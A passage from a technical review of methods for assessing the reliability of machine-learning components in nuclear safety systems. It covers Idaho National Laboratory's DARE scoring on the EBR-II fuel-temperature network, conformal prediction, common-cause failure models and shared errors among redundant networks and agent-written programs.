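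Idaho National Laboratory has developed a score of this kind for control systems. *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023) describes an early version. Shorthill and colleagues later set out the full method, DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation), and tried it on the EBR-II temperature network.

### How DARE scores a prediction

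DARE keeps the training data and measures how close each new prediction lies to it. In the EBR-II case, the coordinates of a training point are the coolant flow, the plenum temperature and the simulated fuel temperature. For a new prediction, the network's own estimate replaces the simulated fuel temperature.

Because the estimate is part of the comparison, DARE can reject some wrong answers to familiar inputs. A flow of 350 kilograms per second with a plenum at 520 °C is common in the training data, and comparing the inputs alone gives a score of at least 0.75. If the network's estimate for those readings is 690 °C, the score falls to zero, because fuel that hot occurs in the training data only with flows of about 260 to 280 kilograms per second and plenum temperatures of about 530 to 570 °C.

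DARE compares two points with a kernel, a function that equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The default kernel is

$$K = \exp\left(-2\,|\ln 0.2|\,\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\ell_i}\right)^2}\,\right)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the points in coordinate $i$. The engineer chooses $\ell_i$, the interpolation length, which is the width of the band around a training point in which interpolation seems credible. At the edge of the band, half a length from the point, $K$ is 0.2.

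Suppose that only one coordinate differs and that its interpolation length is 20 °C. The score is then 0.5 at a distance of

$$\Delta = \frac{20 \times \ln 2}{2\,|\ln 0.2|} \approx 4.3\ \text{°C}$$

Shorthill and colleagues describe a score of 0.5 as within half an interpolation length. At half a length (10 °C here), the score is only 0.2, so the test is stricter than they describe.

A single nearby training point could be an outlier, so DARE averages $K$ over the $N$ nearest points. If the three nearest are 1, 3 and 9 °C away, their kernel values are 0.85, 0.62 and 0.23, which average 0.57. One exact match with no other point nearby would give an average of only 0.33. DARE multiplies the average by the network's accuracy on its training data and accepts the prediction if the result reaches a threshold. For the EBR-II test, the researchers set the accuracy to 1, $N$ to 3 and the threshold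 to 0.5, which they call arbitrary.

Averaging over the three nearest points adds less evidence than it seems to, because the simulations recorded a point every tenth of a second and all three may be consecutive moments of one transient. Requiring neighbours from three different transients would be a better safeguard against outliers.

*Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019) gives two conditions for relying on a prediction. The training data must contain similar examples, and the model must have been accurate on them. DARE tests the first condition directly but the second only partly, because it uses one accuracy figure for the whole training set. This limitation matters for the EBR-II network, which missed its 10 °C criterion at about 16 percent of time steps even on familiar transients.

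### The EBR-II test

The researchers stored the 125 training transients in DARE and ran three test sets of 255 transients each. One set resembled the training data, one had hotter fuel and one had colder fuel. They set all three interpolation lengths to 20, in °C or kilograms per second. The table also includes the single transient with a drifting plenum sensor and corrected counts for the hotter set.

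| Test | Accepted | Wrong and rejected | Correct but rejected | Share of correct estimates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar transients | 383,643 | 80,130 | 46,227 | 10.8% |
| Hotter fuel (corrected) | 161,077 | 108,590 | 240,333 | 59.9% |
| Colder fuel | 209,976 | 121,195 | 178,829 | 46.0% |
| Drifting sensor | 315 | 1,310 | 376 | 54.4% |

Shorthill and colleagues report that DARE accepted no wrong estimates in any of these tests and rejected 68.4 percent of the correct ones in the hotter set. That percentage counts all 348,923 rejected estimates as correct, although their results for the network without DARE include 108,590 wrong estimates on the same transients. If DARE rejected all of those, it rejected 240,333 of the 401,410 correct estimates, or 59.9 percent. The corrected rate is more favorable to DARE, but the correction also means that readers cannot confirm from the published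 counts for this set that every accepted estimate was right.

The familiar set has a smaller discrepancy. One table lists 80,130 wrong estimates and another lists 80,310. Transposed digits would explain the difference, but if the larger number is right, 180 wrong estimates are missing from the rejections and DARE may have accepted them. For the colder set, the report gives the unfiltered network a perfect F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections), but the score should be about 0.87 because 121,195 of the network's estimates were wrong.

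Rejections leave gaps in the information operators receive. DARE accepted 75 percent of the estimates on familiar transients but only 32 percent on the hotter ones. In one hot transient, it accepted estimates from roughly the first 25 seconds and rejected 92 percent of the correct ones. Operators would therefore lose the estimate when they need it most, as the fuel heats up.

The network itself did not get much worse outside its training range. It was right at 84 percent of time steps on the familiar set, 79 percent on the hotter set and 76 percent on the colder one. Shorthill and colleagues argue that a capable model is not necessarily trustworthy, and that accepted estimates can at least be traced to data. This is reasonable for a reactor, because nobody watching the display could tell which estimates on the hotter set were right. They concede that DARE would be a poor fit for some models,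 such as networks trained to obey the equations of heat and flow, which may stay accurate well beyond their training data.

### Why no wrong estimate got through

A score of 0.5 requires a close match in the training data, which makes the absence of accepted errors less surprising. If three kernel values average at least 0.5, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so some training point lies within 4.3 units of the new prediction, with all three coordinates combined. That point's stored fuel temperature is within 4.3 °C of the network's estimate, and its flow and plenum temperature are nearly the same as the current readings.

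For the estimate to be wrong by more than 10 °C, the true fuel temperature would have to differ from the stored one by at least 5.7 °C even though the readings were almost identical. Across the training data, the fuel temperature spans 92 °C and the plenum temperature spans 81 °C, so the fuel temperature changes by about 1.1 °C per degree in the plenum. If that ratio held everywhere, the largest possible error in an accepted estimate would be about 7 °C, or about 10 °C with interpolation lengths of 30 instead of 20.

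This calculation is rough, since fuel and plenum do not heat up in step during a fast transient, but it is consistent with what happened when the researchers tuned the lengths. The values that worked best on the training data were 26.8 kilograms per second for flow and 22.8 °C for the plenum. With these values, DARE accepted no wrong estimates on the training data. On the familiar test set, it rejected fewer correct estimates than before (6.8 percent) but accepted some wrong ones. The text gives their number as about 500, but the table gives them as 2 percent of accepted estimates, which would be about 8,000. Shorthill and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose the lengths on engineering grounds and leave a margin.

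The calculation also suggests that the network may add little. Whenever DARE accepts an estimate, a stored simulation has nearly the same readings and nearly the same answer. Averaging the nearest stored temperatures would therefore give operators much the same number, and such a lookup is easy with two inputs.

Both the lookup and DARE work less well with many inputs, because small differences add up. If each of three coordinates differs from a training point by 2 units, the kernel value is 0.57. With fourteen such coordinates, it is 0.30, and DARE would reject the prediction even though each coordinate is just as close to the training data. Engineers could lengthen the bands to compensate, but that would weaken the check on each coordinate. Shorthill and colleagues leave the problem of many inputs to future work.

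The protection fails if the same readings can accompany different fuel temperatures, as could happen if the second pump responded late. The network would give its usual estimate, and DARE would accept it because it matched the stored data.

### Is the score a failure probability?

Shorthill and colleagues define the score as the probability that a prediction succeeds, and one minus the score as the probability that it fails. A probability of this kind is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about half of all predictions with a score of 0.5 turn out wrong. Calibration would be very valuable here. If $q(x)$ were a calibrated failure probability for each input, the overall probability of failure on demand would simply be its average over the operational profile:

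$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,q(x)$$

A method that predicts when the network fails would then also predict how often.

DARE's score fails this test. On the familiar transients, DARE accepted 383,643 estimates with scores between 0.5 and 1. Even if those scores averaged 0.9, a calibrated score would imply about 38,000 errors, and the researchers report none. Low scores also fail it. Among estimates that scored below 0.5, 37 percent were correct on the familiar transients, 60 percent on the colder ones and 69 percent on the hotter ones. An analyst could replace each score with the observed success rate for predictions with similar scores, but those rates would depend on which transients the plant went through.

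The score also depends on choices that have no effect on the network. At 4.3 °C from a training point, it is 0.5 with an interpolation length of 20 °C and 0.06 with a length of 5 °C, the stricter setting the researchers also tried. DARE also offers other kernels. At the same distance and a length of 20 °C, a linear kernel gives 0.66, a Gaussian kernel 0.74 and a flat "top-hat" kernel 1. Shorthill and colleagues found no kernel better than the others. These are all reasonable ways to measure similarity, but the network's failure probability on a given set of demands doesn't depend on which one is used.

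They nevertheless derive a reliability formula from the score. If $\mu$ is the average closeness and $Q$ the training accuracy, the probability of getting through $u$ demands without a failure is

$$R(u) = Q\,e^{-(1-Q\mu)\,u}$$

With $Q = 1$ and $\mu = 0.95$, the chance of surviving 100 demands is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 percent. At ten estimates per second, 100 demands take ten seconds, so the formula predicts that a network with excellent data coverage will almost certainly fail within the first ten seconds of a transient.

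Shorthill and colleagues advise caution with this result, partly because the calculated reliability declines with use, whereas software does not wear out. This objection is mistaken, because a longer unbroken run of successes is less likely even for a component that never changes, just as a hundred heads in a row are far less likely than ten. The error is in the input, because a similarity of 0.95 does not mean that 5 percent of estimates fail. The factor $Q$ in front is also wrong, because it gives a network with 84 percent accuracy a 16 percent chance of having failed before its first demand.

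Their alternative is to use $Q\mu$ itself as a constant reliability. This removes the decline but keeps the uncalibrated input. An analyst who followed it would enter a failure probability of 0.05 in the fault tree based on an interpolation length that someone chose.

If none of the 255 familiar transients contained an accepted error, the zero-failure bound implies, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of an accepted error is no more than about 1.2 percent per transient. The bound holds for the mix of pump failures that the researchers simulated, with DARE's settings fixed. It depends on the scores only through the decision to accept or reject.

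A more direct way to get a probability is to model the error itself. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) propose doing this for a network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats errors at similar inputs as related and gives an expected error and a spread for each new input. Suppose such a model predicted an error of 2 °C for the EBR-II network, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The probability of missing the 10 °C criterion would then be about 2.4 percent. This is the kind of probability needed, but it depends on the assumption that even errors far from the mean follow a bell curve, which engineers would have to check against observed failures.

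Wang, Lin and Dinh also used uncertainty estimates, in their case to recognise unfamiliar data for networks built for EBR-II. They report that this works with a suitable algorithm and threshold, so the engineer must make an important choice, as with DARE.

### Distance from the training data in a simulated accident

The DARE software is in its alpha phase and has been tested on only two types of network, according to Chen and Bao's *DARE*, Idaho's product page for it. The closest recent work in the nuclear field applies a different distance measure to a much longer accident.

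Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, trained a network to imitate MAAP, a program that simulates severe reactor accidents. For a total loss of component cooling water at a Korean reactor, the network predicts ten plant variables, such as pressures and water levels, over 72 hours. It predicts in 15-minute steps and uses its own earlier predictions as inputs, so errors can build up. The researchers count a run as a failure if it fits MAAP's result worse than a constant prediction of each variable's average would. By this definition, 35 of 1,100 test runs failed.

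To find these failures without running MAAP, they measured the Mahalanobis distance of each predicted state $z$ from the training data:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-m)}$$

Here $m$ is the average training state, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. The researchers use a generalised inverse, which also works if some variables are redundant. In the EBR-II data, for example, a hot plenum tends to go with a low flow, so a hot plenum with a high flow would be far from the average by this measure, even if each reading were ordinary on its own.

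The Mahalanobis distance is quick to calculate because it needs only an average and a table of correlations, whereas DARE needs every training point. But it treats the training data as one rounded cloud, so it cannot detect a gap in the middle. Jeong and colleagues measured both distances for the true accident histories. The distance to the nearest training points had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the errors of an earlier version of the network, compared with 0.70 for the Mahalanobis distance. This favours DARE's approach where it is practical.

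They averaged the distance over each run and accepted runs below a threshold, which they set at the 40th percentile of 550 calibration runs. Of 550 other runs, 202 passed and 348 would go to MAAP for a full simulation. All 18 failures were among the rejected runs. Picking 202 runs at random would avoid all 18 only about once in 4,500 tries, so the distance clearly helps identify failures. The upper limit on the failure probability of an accepted run is 1.47 percent, but the researchers call this limit nominal because they chose the 40 percent level after comparing options on the same runs.

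Screening worked less well under a different definition of failure. The researchers also checked the temperature at the core exit, and counted a violation if the predicted peak was off by more than 100 °C, if the prediction reached 1,204 °C more than an hour too early or too late, or if only one of the prediction and MAAP reached 1,204 °C. Averaged over four versions of the network, 8.8 percent of accepted runs had a violation. For the main version, the figure without screening was 21.3 percent. That version's distance score separated violations from sound runs only slightly better than chance. Given one of each, it ranked the violation as more distant 58 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the original kind of failure.

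The two definitions can diverge widely. In the run with the worst overall fit, the peak temperature was off by only 39 °C, well within the tolerance. Engineers therefore have to validate a score against the specific failure in their fault tree, since good results on general accuracy may not carry over to it. Jeong and colleagues say that their distance is not a calibrated failure probability and that a small value cannot rule out an error.

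### Forecasting the hazard

A wrong output can be harmless. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and still keeps a safe distance. The paper's monitor therefore forecasts a safety metric rather than whether the network is wrong. The metric is a number that shows how close the whole system is to breaking a safety requirement. For a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, it is the aircraft's distance from the line minus 5 metres, and a positive value is a violation.

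The monitor receives the learned component's recent outputs, recent values of the metric and a description of conditions such as cloud cover. A second network uses these inputs to forecast a range of possible values for the metric over the next three seconds. Engineers can set the alarm to respond to the median forecast or to a pessimistic one, such as the 0.995 quantile, which the true value should exceed only 0.5 percent of the time. The monitor does not need the component's weights or training data, so it suits companies that buy the component from a supplier.

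Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks in simulation. The table gives the results of the best one.

| Requirement | Violations caught, median | Alarms that were right, median | Violations caught, pessimistic | Alarms that were right, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | 98.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 92% |
| Aircraft heading | 62% | 80% | 93% | 31% |
| Car stays in lane | 63% | 88% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

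For aircraft position, the pessimistic forecast missed about 17 of some 49,000 violations. For heading, it missed 7 percent of violations, even though more than two-thirds of its alarms were false. The 0.995 quantile refers to all moments in the simulation, and the forecast may do worst just before a violation, so the quantile does not mean that the monitor catches 99.5 percent of violations.

False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in service than in the aircraft data, which contain many violations. If violations were a hundred times rarer and the monitor raised false alarms as often as before, the share of position alarms that are correct would fall from 92 to about 11 percent. Operators who see about eight false alarms for each real one may start to ignore the alarms.

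The method would be hard to transfer to the EBR-II network. The natural safety metric there is the margin between the fuel temperature and its limit, but operators usually cannot measure that temperature, so the monitor would have to forecast a substitute such as the plenum temperature. Three seconds would also be a short warning for a pump that takes tens of seconds to speed up. When Sharifi and colleagues extended the forecasts to 12 seconds, they generally became less accurate.

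### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each output an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability. It works for any model and any error distribution. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), including a member of the NRC's staff, explain the method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* and say they know of no earlier use of it in nuclear engineering.

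The simplest version needs a set of $n$ calibration examples that the network did not see in training. Engineers record the network's error on each one, sort the errors by size and take the error at position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose they run 99 EBR-II transients and record the largest error in each. For 95 percent coverage, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 14 °C, the largest error in the next transient will be at most 14 °C with a probability of at least 95 percent. A controller could then treat an estimate of 680 °C as possibly 694 °C.

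If the next transient comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest. This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The condition fails if the plant's pumps age, a sensor drifts or the network is retrained. The interval then keeps its width, and nothing in the calculation shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

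The method also needs many tests. With $n$ calibration transients, the smallest chance of a miss that it can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$. This is 0.4 percent for the 255 familiar transients, and guaranteeing at most one miss in 10,000 would take 9,999 transients. The zero-failure bound for 255 transients is higher, at 1.2 percent, because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce an interval that misses more often.

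The guarantee is also an average over demands. If severe events make up 0.1 percent of demands, the intervals could miss the true value in every severe event and still contain it in 95 percent of all demands. Wu and colleagues also point out that the basic method gives every prediction an interval of the same width, even when the model is far more accurate in some regions than in others. A refinement trains a second model to predict the size of the error and scales the interval accordingly.

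They compared these options on artificial data whose true spread was ten times larger in the middle of the range than at the ends. The basic conformal intervals had the same width everywhere, so they were too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. Results were similar for two other common techniques, a Gaussian process with a fixed noise level and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how the output varies. The refined conformal method came close to the true spread when decision trees predicted both the value and the size of the error, but did less well when neural networks predicted both. Deep ensembles, in which several separately trained networks each predict a value and a spread, also did well. For a controller, the difference matters most in unusual conditions, where a constant width is likely to be too narrow.

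### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

An operating plant produces plenty of inputs and outputs but few known correct answers to check the outputs against. Several methods try to estimate a network's current error rate from this unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed one of the simplest in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), for classifiers that attach a confidence to each answer. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 percent of its labelled test images. Engineers find the confidence level, say 0.7, that it falls below on 10 percent of those images. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 25 percent of new images, the estimated error rate is 25 percent. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

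Recent methods for estimating a learned component's error rate are accurate enough to detect a large decline in performance, but too coarse for a fault tree. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) presents a method whose estimates were mostly within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. In one test in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), on altered CIFAR-10 photographs, estimates of the classifier's performance based on raw confidence were off by about 40 percentage points on average, and those from the best methods by 8.5. An analyst who needs to know whether the error rate is 0.01 or 0.001 cannot use an estimate that may be off by 0.1.

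A network can be confident when it is wrong, which makes performance estimates based on its confidence too optimistic. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, general-purpose model and measures how well the network agrees with a blend of the two. This improved the estimates in its experiments, but the method would still miss errors that both models share.

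Garg and colleagues prove that no method can determine a classifier's accuracy on new data without assumptions about the classifier, unless the old data and the new inputs together fix the relationship between inputs and correct answers.

Suppose a monitor reports a pump fault whenever vibration is high. In the test data, 10 percent of pumps are faulty, and vibration is high in 90 percent of faulty pumps and 10 percent of healthy ones, so the monitor is wrong 10 percent of the time. At a new plant, vibration is high half the time, and nobody has inspected the pumps.

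| Explanation for the extra vibration | What stays the same | Monitor's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pumps are faulty | How often faulty and healthy pumps vibrate | 10% |
| Something else, such as the mounting, causes more vibration | The chance that a vibrating pump is faulty (one half) | 26% |

Both explanations fit the vibration readings exactly, so no calculation on those readings can show which is correct. Statisticians call the first case label shift and the second covariate shift. An estimator that is right for one is wrong for the other, and the plant might match neither. If all the extra vibration came from healthy pumps, the error rate would be higher still.

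Collecting more unlabelled readings does not help when conditions change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about prediction sets, the classifier equivalent of conformal intervals. More unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but cannot reveal how the correct answers depend on the inputs. Guarantees become possible once engineers can justify an assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old ones.

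According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the most common assumption is that the same input still has the same correct answer. This holds when the frequency or severity of pump slowdowns changes, but not when sensors drift, because a plenum reading of 540 °C then no longer means what it did in the training data. The paper addresses cases where both kinds of change happen together, as they easily could in an ageing plant.

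### Three disturbances at EBR-II

The methods differ most in which disturbances they would detect. The table compares the methods on three disturbances that could affect the EBR-II network. Only the first two entries for DARE come from experiments, and the rest follow from how each method works.

| Method | Hotter fuel than in training | Drifting plenum sensor | Second pump responds late |
|---|---|---|---|
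| DARE | Rejects most estimates | Rejects estimates once the readings match no training state | Accepts wrong estimates if the readings stay familiar |
| Mahalanobis distance | Rises as the state moves away from the average | Rises only if the combination of readings is unusual | Stays low if the readings stay familiar |
| Safety-metric forecast | Can warn if its training included such cases | May inherit the sensor's error | Can warn if pump speeds are among its inputs |
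| Conformal interval | Keeps its width and loses its guarantee | Keeps its width and loses its guarantee | Keeps its width and loses its guarantee |
| Estimate from unlabelled data | May show a higher average error after many transients | Relies on an assumption that drift violates | Relies on an assumption that the delay violates |

The late pump is the hardest case because the network's two inputs lack the information that would reveal the error. That information is available in the plant, since the researchers' fourteen simulated measurements included the speeds of both pumps. The speeds may have added little to the network's accuracy in simulations where the second pump always responded at once, but a monitor can use inputs that the network does not. If DARE also compared pump speeds with the training data, it would find no stored transient in which the first pump was at half speed and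 the second had not yet reacted, and it would reject the estimate.

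## From wrong outputs to system failure frequency

Most tests measure the share of individual estimates that are wrong, which is not the same as the $p$ in the fault tree. To derive $p$ from that share, an analyst has to know how long errors last, how the plant responds to them, and what other equipment can compensate for them.

### How long errors last

Fuel and pumps respond slowly, so one wrong estimate lasting a tenth of a second has almost no effect on them. Suppose the EBR-II controller can act on wrong estimates for up to 5 seconds (50 time steps) before the fuel overheats. Two networks are each wrong at 1 percent of time steps. Network A's errors are independent of each other, while network B's come in runs of 200 steps. If a transient has $N$ steps, the error rate is $\varepsilon$, the average run is $\bar L$ steps long and the plant tolerates $m$ steps, the expected number of dangerous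 runs per transient is

$$\frac{N\varepsilon}{\bar L}\; P(L > m)$$

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimates per transient | 20 | 20 |
| Runs of errors per transient | about 20 | 0.1 |
| Share of runs longer than 5 seconds | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 |
| Transients with a dangerous run | practically none | about 10% |

Filtering widens the difference. If the controller uses the median of the last eleven estimates, it receives a wrong value from network A only when at least six of the eleven are wrong, which happens in fewer than one transient in a million. The same filter only delays network B's runs of wrong estimates by half a second.

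For the EBR-II network, an analyst would also need to know whether the estimates in each run of errors were too high or too low, and when the run occurred. A long run of high estimates might only speed up the second pump needlessly, and a run of low ones might end before the pump has to respond.

### Errors that feed on themselves

A controller's mistakes can also change its later inputs, as when a low estimate delays the second pump and the fuel gets hotter than any in the training data. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this effect in 2010 for controllers that learn by imitating an expert. If such a controller errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert would have reached, then in the worst case its first error takes it into unfamiliar situations, where it errs at every later step. The expected number of wrong steps over $N$ steps is then roughly $\varepsilon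 N^2/2$, compared with $\varepsilon N$ if errors didn't affect later inputs. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $N = 2{,}000$, that is almost 200 wrong steps instead of 0.2.

Feedback can also reduce errors. If a car steers slightly too far left, the lane appears further to the right in the next image, and the controller can correct the steering. Whether errors grow or shrink depends on the plant and the controller together, so a test on recorded data cannot show which will happen.

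In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Felipe Codevilla and colleagues compared networks' errors in predicting recorded driving commands with how well the same networks drove a simulated car. Low error on the recordings did not reliably mean good driving, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently. Error tracked driving quality more closely when the researchers chose more suitable validation data and error metrics. They studied general driving quality, not rare accidents, so their results provide no factor for converting component error into accident frequency in a fault tree.

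Adelard describes another way a learned component can disturb a control loop. Its output may be so sensitive to noise that it oscillates while the true signal is constant. The pump would then keep speeding up and slowing down, even if each estimate were within 10 °C of the true temperature.

The direct way to estimate $p$ is to connect the network to a plant simulator, let its outputs control the simulated pumps, and count the transients in which the fuel overheats.

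### Redundant channels

Plants protect themselves against single failures by installing several channels that do the same job. If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other, both fail together once in a million. Common causes spoil this arithmetic. The beta factor model, a standard tool in nuclear risk assessment, assumes that a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures strikes all channels at once. If each channel's failure probability is $Q$, the probability that both fail is

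$$Q_{\text{both}} = \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)\,Q\big)^2$$

| Share of failures with a common cause, $\beta$ | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the common causes contribute over 99 percent of the result, and a third channel would improve it by less than 1 percent.

Identical networks that receive identical inputs have a $\beta$ of 1. Giving each network its own sensor may lower $\beta$ only slightly, because a network's errors tend to fill whole regions of its input space. Suppose a network fails whenever it receives a plenum temperature between 540 and 545 °C, and two copies use thermometers whose readings differ by 0.5 °C. When the first copy fails, the second also fails about 90 percent of the time.

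### Do different designs fail on different inputs?

Designers can try to lower $\beta$ by having separate teams write separate versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each independently wrote a version of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

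*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed a 200-case screening test. On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and they appeared across languages and agent systems.

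Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times per million inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed in the test.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the gain voting actually delivers divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. For these average failure counts, it is about 66 percent. But the 115 expected coincidences imply that a trio of independent programs would fail only about 0.3 times per million, and the real trios failed roughly 400 times as often. An analyst who multiplied the separate failure probabilities would have underestimated the failure rate by that factor.

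The ratio of 429 to 115 is much smaller because it counts an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which twenty fail. Fault trees need the failure probability of the particular combination of programs installed, so the larger discrepancy is the relevant one.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a theoretical explanation in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly developed version fails on input $x$. Even if teams work with no contact at all, the average probability that two versions fail together is

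$$\sum_x P(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

where $p$ is the average failure probability of one version and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Then $p$ is 0.001 and two versions fail together once in 10,000 demands, the same as with a $\beta$ of 0.1, although nobody copied anyone's mistake.

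Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this to teams that use different methods. The squared term becomes $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$, and the result can fall below $p^2$ if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. For neural networks, this suggests that the second network should have different information. A second EBR-II network that also receives both pump speeds could be right in the late-pump transients where the first is wrong. A network with the same two inputs and the same simulated training data would probably be wrong in the same transients, whatever its architecture.

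### Measured overlap between networks

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured shared errors among networks that detect cars, people and other objects in images from a driving simulator. They counted an error whenever a detector missed an object or reported one that was not there. The first detector was wrong on 19 percent of objects, and all five in their main set were wrong together on 4.4 percent. If five detectors were each independently wrong on 20 percent of objects, all five would be wrong together on about 0.03 percent.

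They also tested all 21 pairs from a set of seven detectors. For each pair, they report how often both detectors are wrong and how often at least one is. Readers can use these two rates to calculate what share of an average detector's errors the other also makes.

| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 23.2% | 77% |
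| YOLOv5n and SSD (different designs) | 15.8% | 29.8% | 69% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR (different designs) | 9.6% | 27.5% | 52% |
| FCOS and SSD (different designs) | 7.1% | 32.2% | 36% |

All 21 pairs fall between these two extremes, 36 and 77 percent. Chance alone would produce about 20 percent, because the detectors are wrong so often. The researchers conclude that detectors with different architectures share fewer errors. This is generally true, but YOLOv5n and SSD, the pair most often wrong together, have different architectures. Without measuring the overlap, a difference in architecture is therefore weak evidence that two detectors make different errors.

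Using different camera positions helped less than using different networks. When one network received images from five cameras up to 0.6 metres to either side of the centre, it got 9.7 percent of objects wrong in all five views. Every voting rule the researchers tried also gave a lower precision score than the centre camera alone, partly because the outer cameras saw some objects poorly or not at all. With different networks, majority voting raised the score from 0.52 for one network to 0.61 for four, but the score fell to 0.56 with five. The share of objects that every view or network gets wrong shows only the best that voting could achieve, and a real voting rule can do much worse.

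These detectors have error rates far above what would be acceptable in a protection system, so this experiment doesn't show whether two networks that each fail once in 10,000 demands would share a larger or smaller fraction of their failures than these detectors do. The remaining errors might be the hardest cases, which would make the overlap larger. Even so, claiming a $\beta$ of 0.1 for two networks trained on similar data would need strong evidence.

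### Idaho's common cause model

Idaho National Laboratory estimates $\beta$ for conventional software without using failure data. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) combines two older techniques into a "hybrid" method. The first is a version of the beta factor model that lets one component belong to several groups, each with its own $\beta$. The second is a scoring table. An analyst grades a group's defences against shared failures on eight factors, looks up the points for each grade, adds them and divides the total by 100,000 to get the group's $\beta$.

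Their example is the reactor trip system with eight identical bistable processors, two in each of four divisions. Each division has its own sensors. The eight processors form one group because they run the same software, and the two in each division form a smaller group because they also share inputs. The large group has no diversity, so it gets 23,976 points for that factor. It gets 10,112 for input similarity, because four sets of sensors for eight processors count as a partial defence. Its total across all factors is 42,918 points, so $\beta$ is 0.429. For each pair, $\beta$ is 0.568.

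| Processors that fail | Calculation | Probability per demand |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.429 × 1.871 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both in one division | 0.568 × 1.871 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One alone | The remainder | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The model gets the main point right, since software failures almost never stay within one processor. Its weakness is that the points started from weights that reliability engineers chose for hardware, where $\beta$ could not exceed 0.3. The Idaho team raised the maximum to 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity and human factors, but had no records of shared software failures to check the result against. The 0.429 figure also depends heavily on treating separate sensors as a partial defence, although four healthy thermometers in the same plant give nearly the same reading.

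For neural networks, several factors would need new definitions as well as new points.

| Factor | Largest contribution to $\beta$ | What would have to change for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.24 | Count differences in training data, simulator and inputs, and give little credit for a different programming language |
| Input similarity | 0.24 | Compare the difference between readings with the size of the regions where the network fails |
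| Testing | 0.12 | Give credit for shared errors measured on the same demands |
| Human-machine interface | 0.12 | Include people who label or select data for several networks |
| Understanding and analysis | 0.08 each | Set a grade for components whose behaviour engineers cannot trace through the weights |
| Safety culture and control | 0.07 and 0.05 | Probably little |

In the 2024 report, Shorthill and colleagues changed how analysts form the groups. They sort what components share into inputs, functional requirements and software designs, and define a group for each combination. One shared input, two functions and two designs give nine groups. Training data could become a fourth category. They also removed the diversity factor from the scoring table but kept the same points for the other seven factors, so the worst possible grades now add up to only 0.76, although two identical networks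 with identical inputs should score 1. They leave finding the failure probability of each group to future research.

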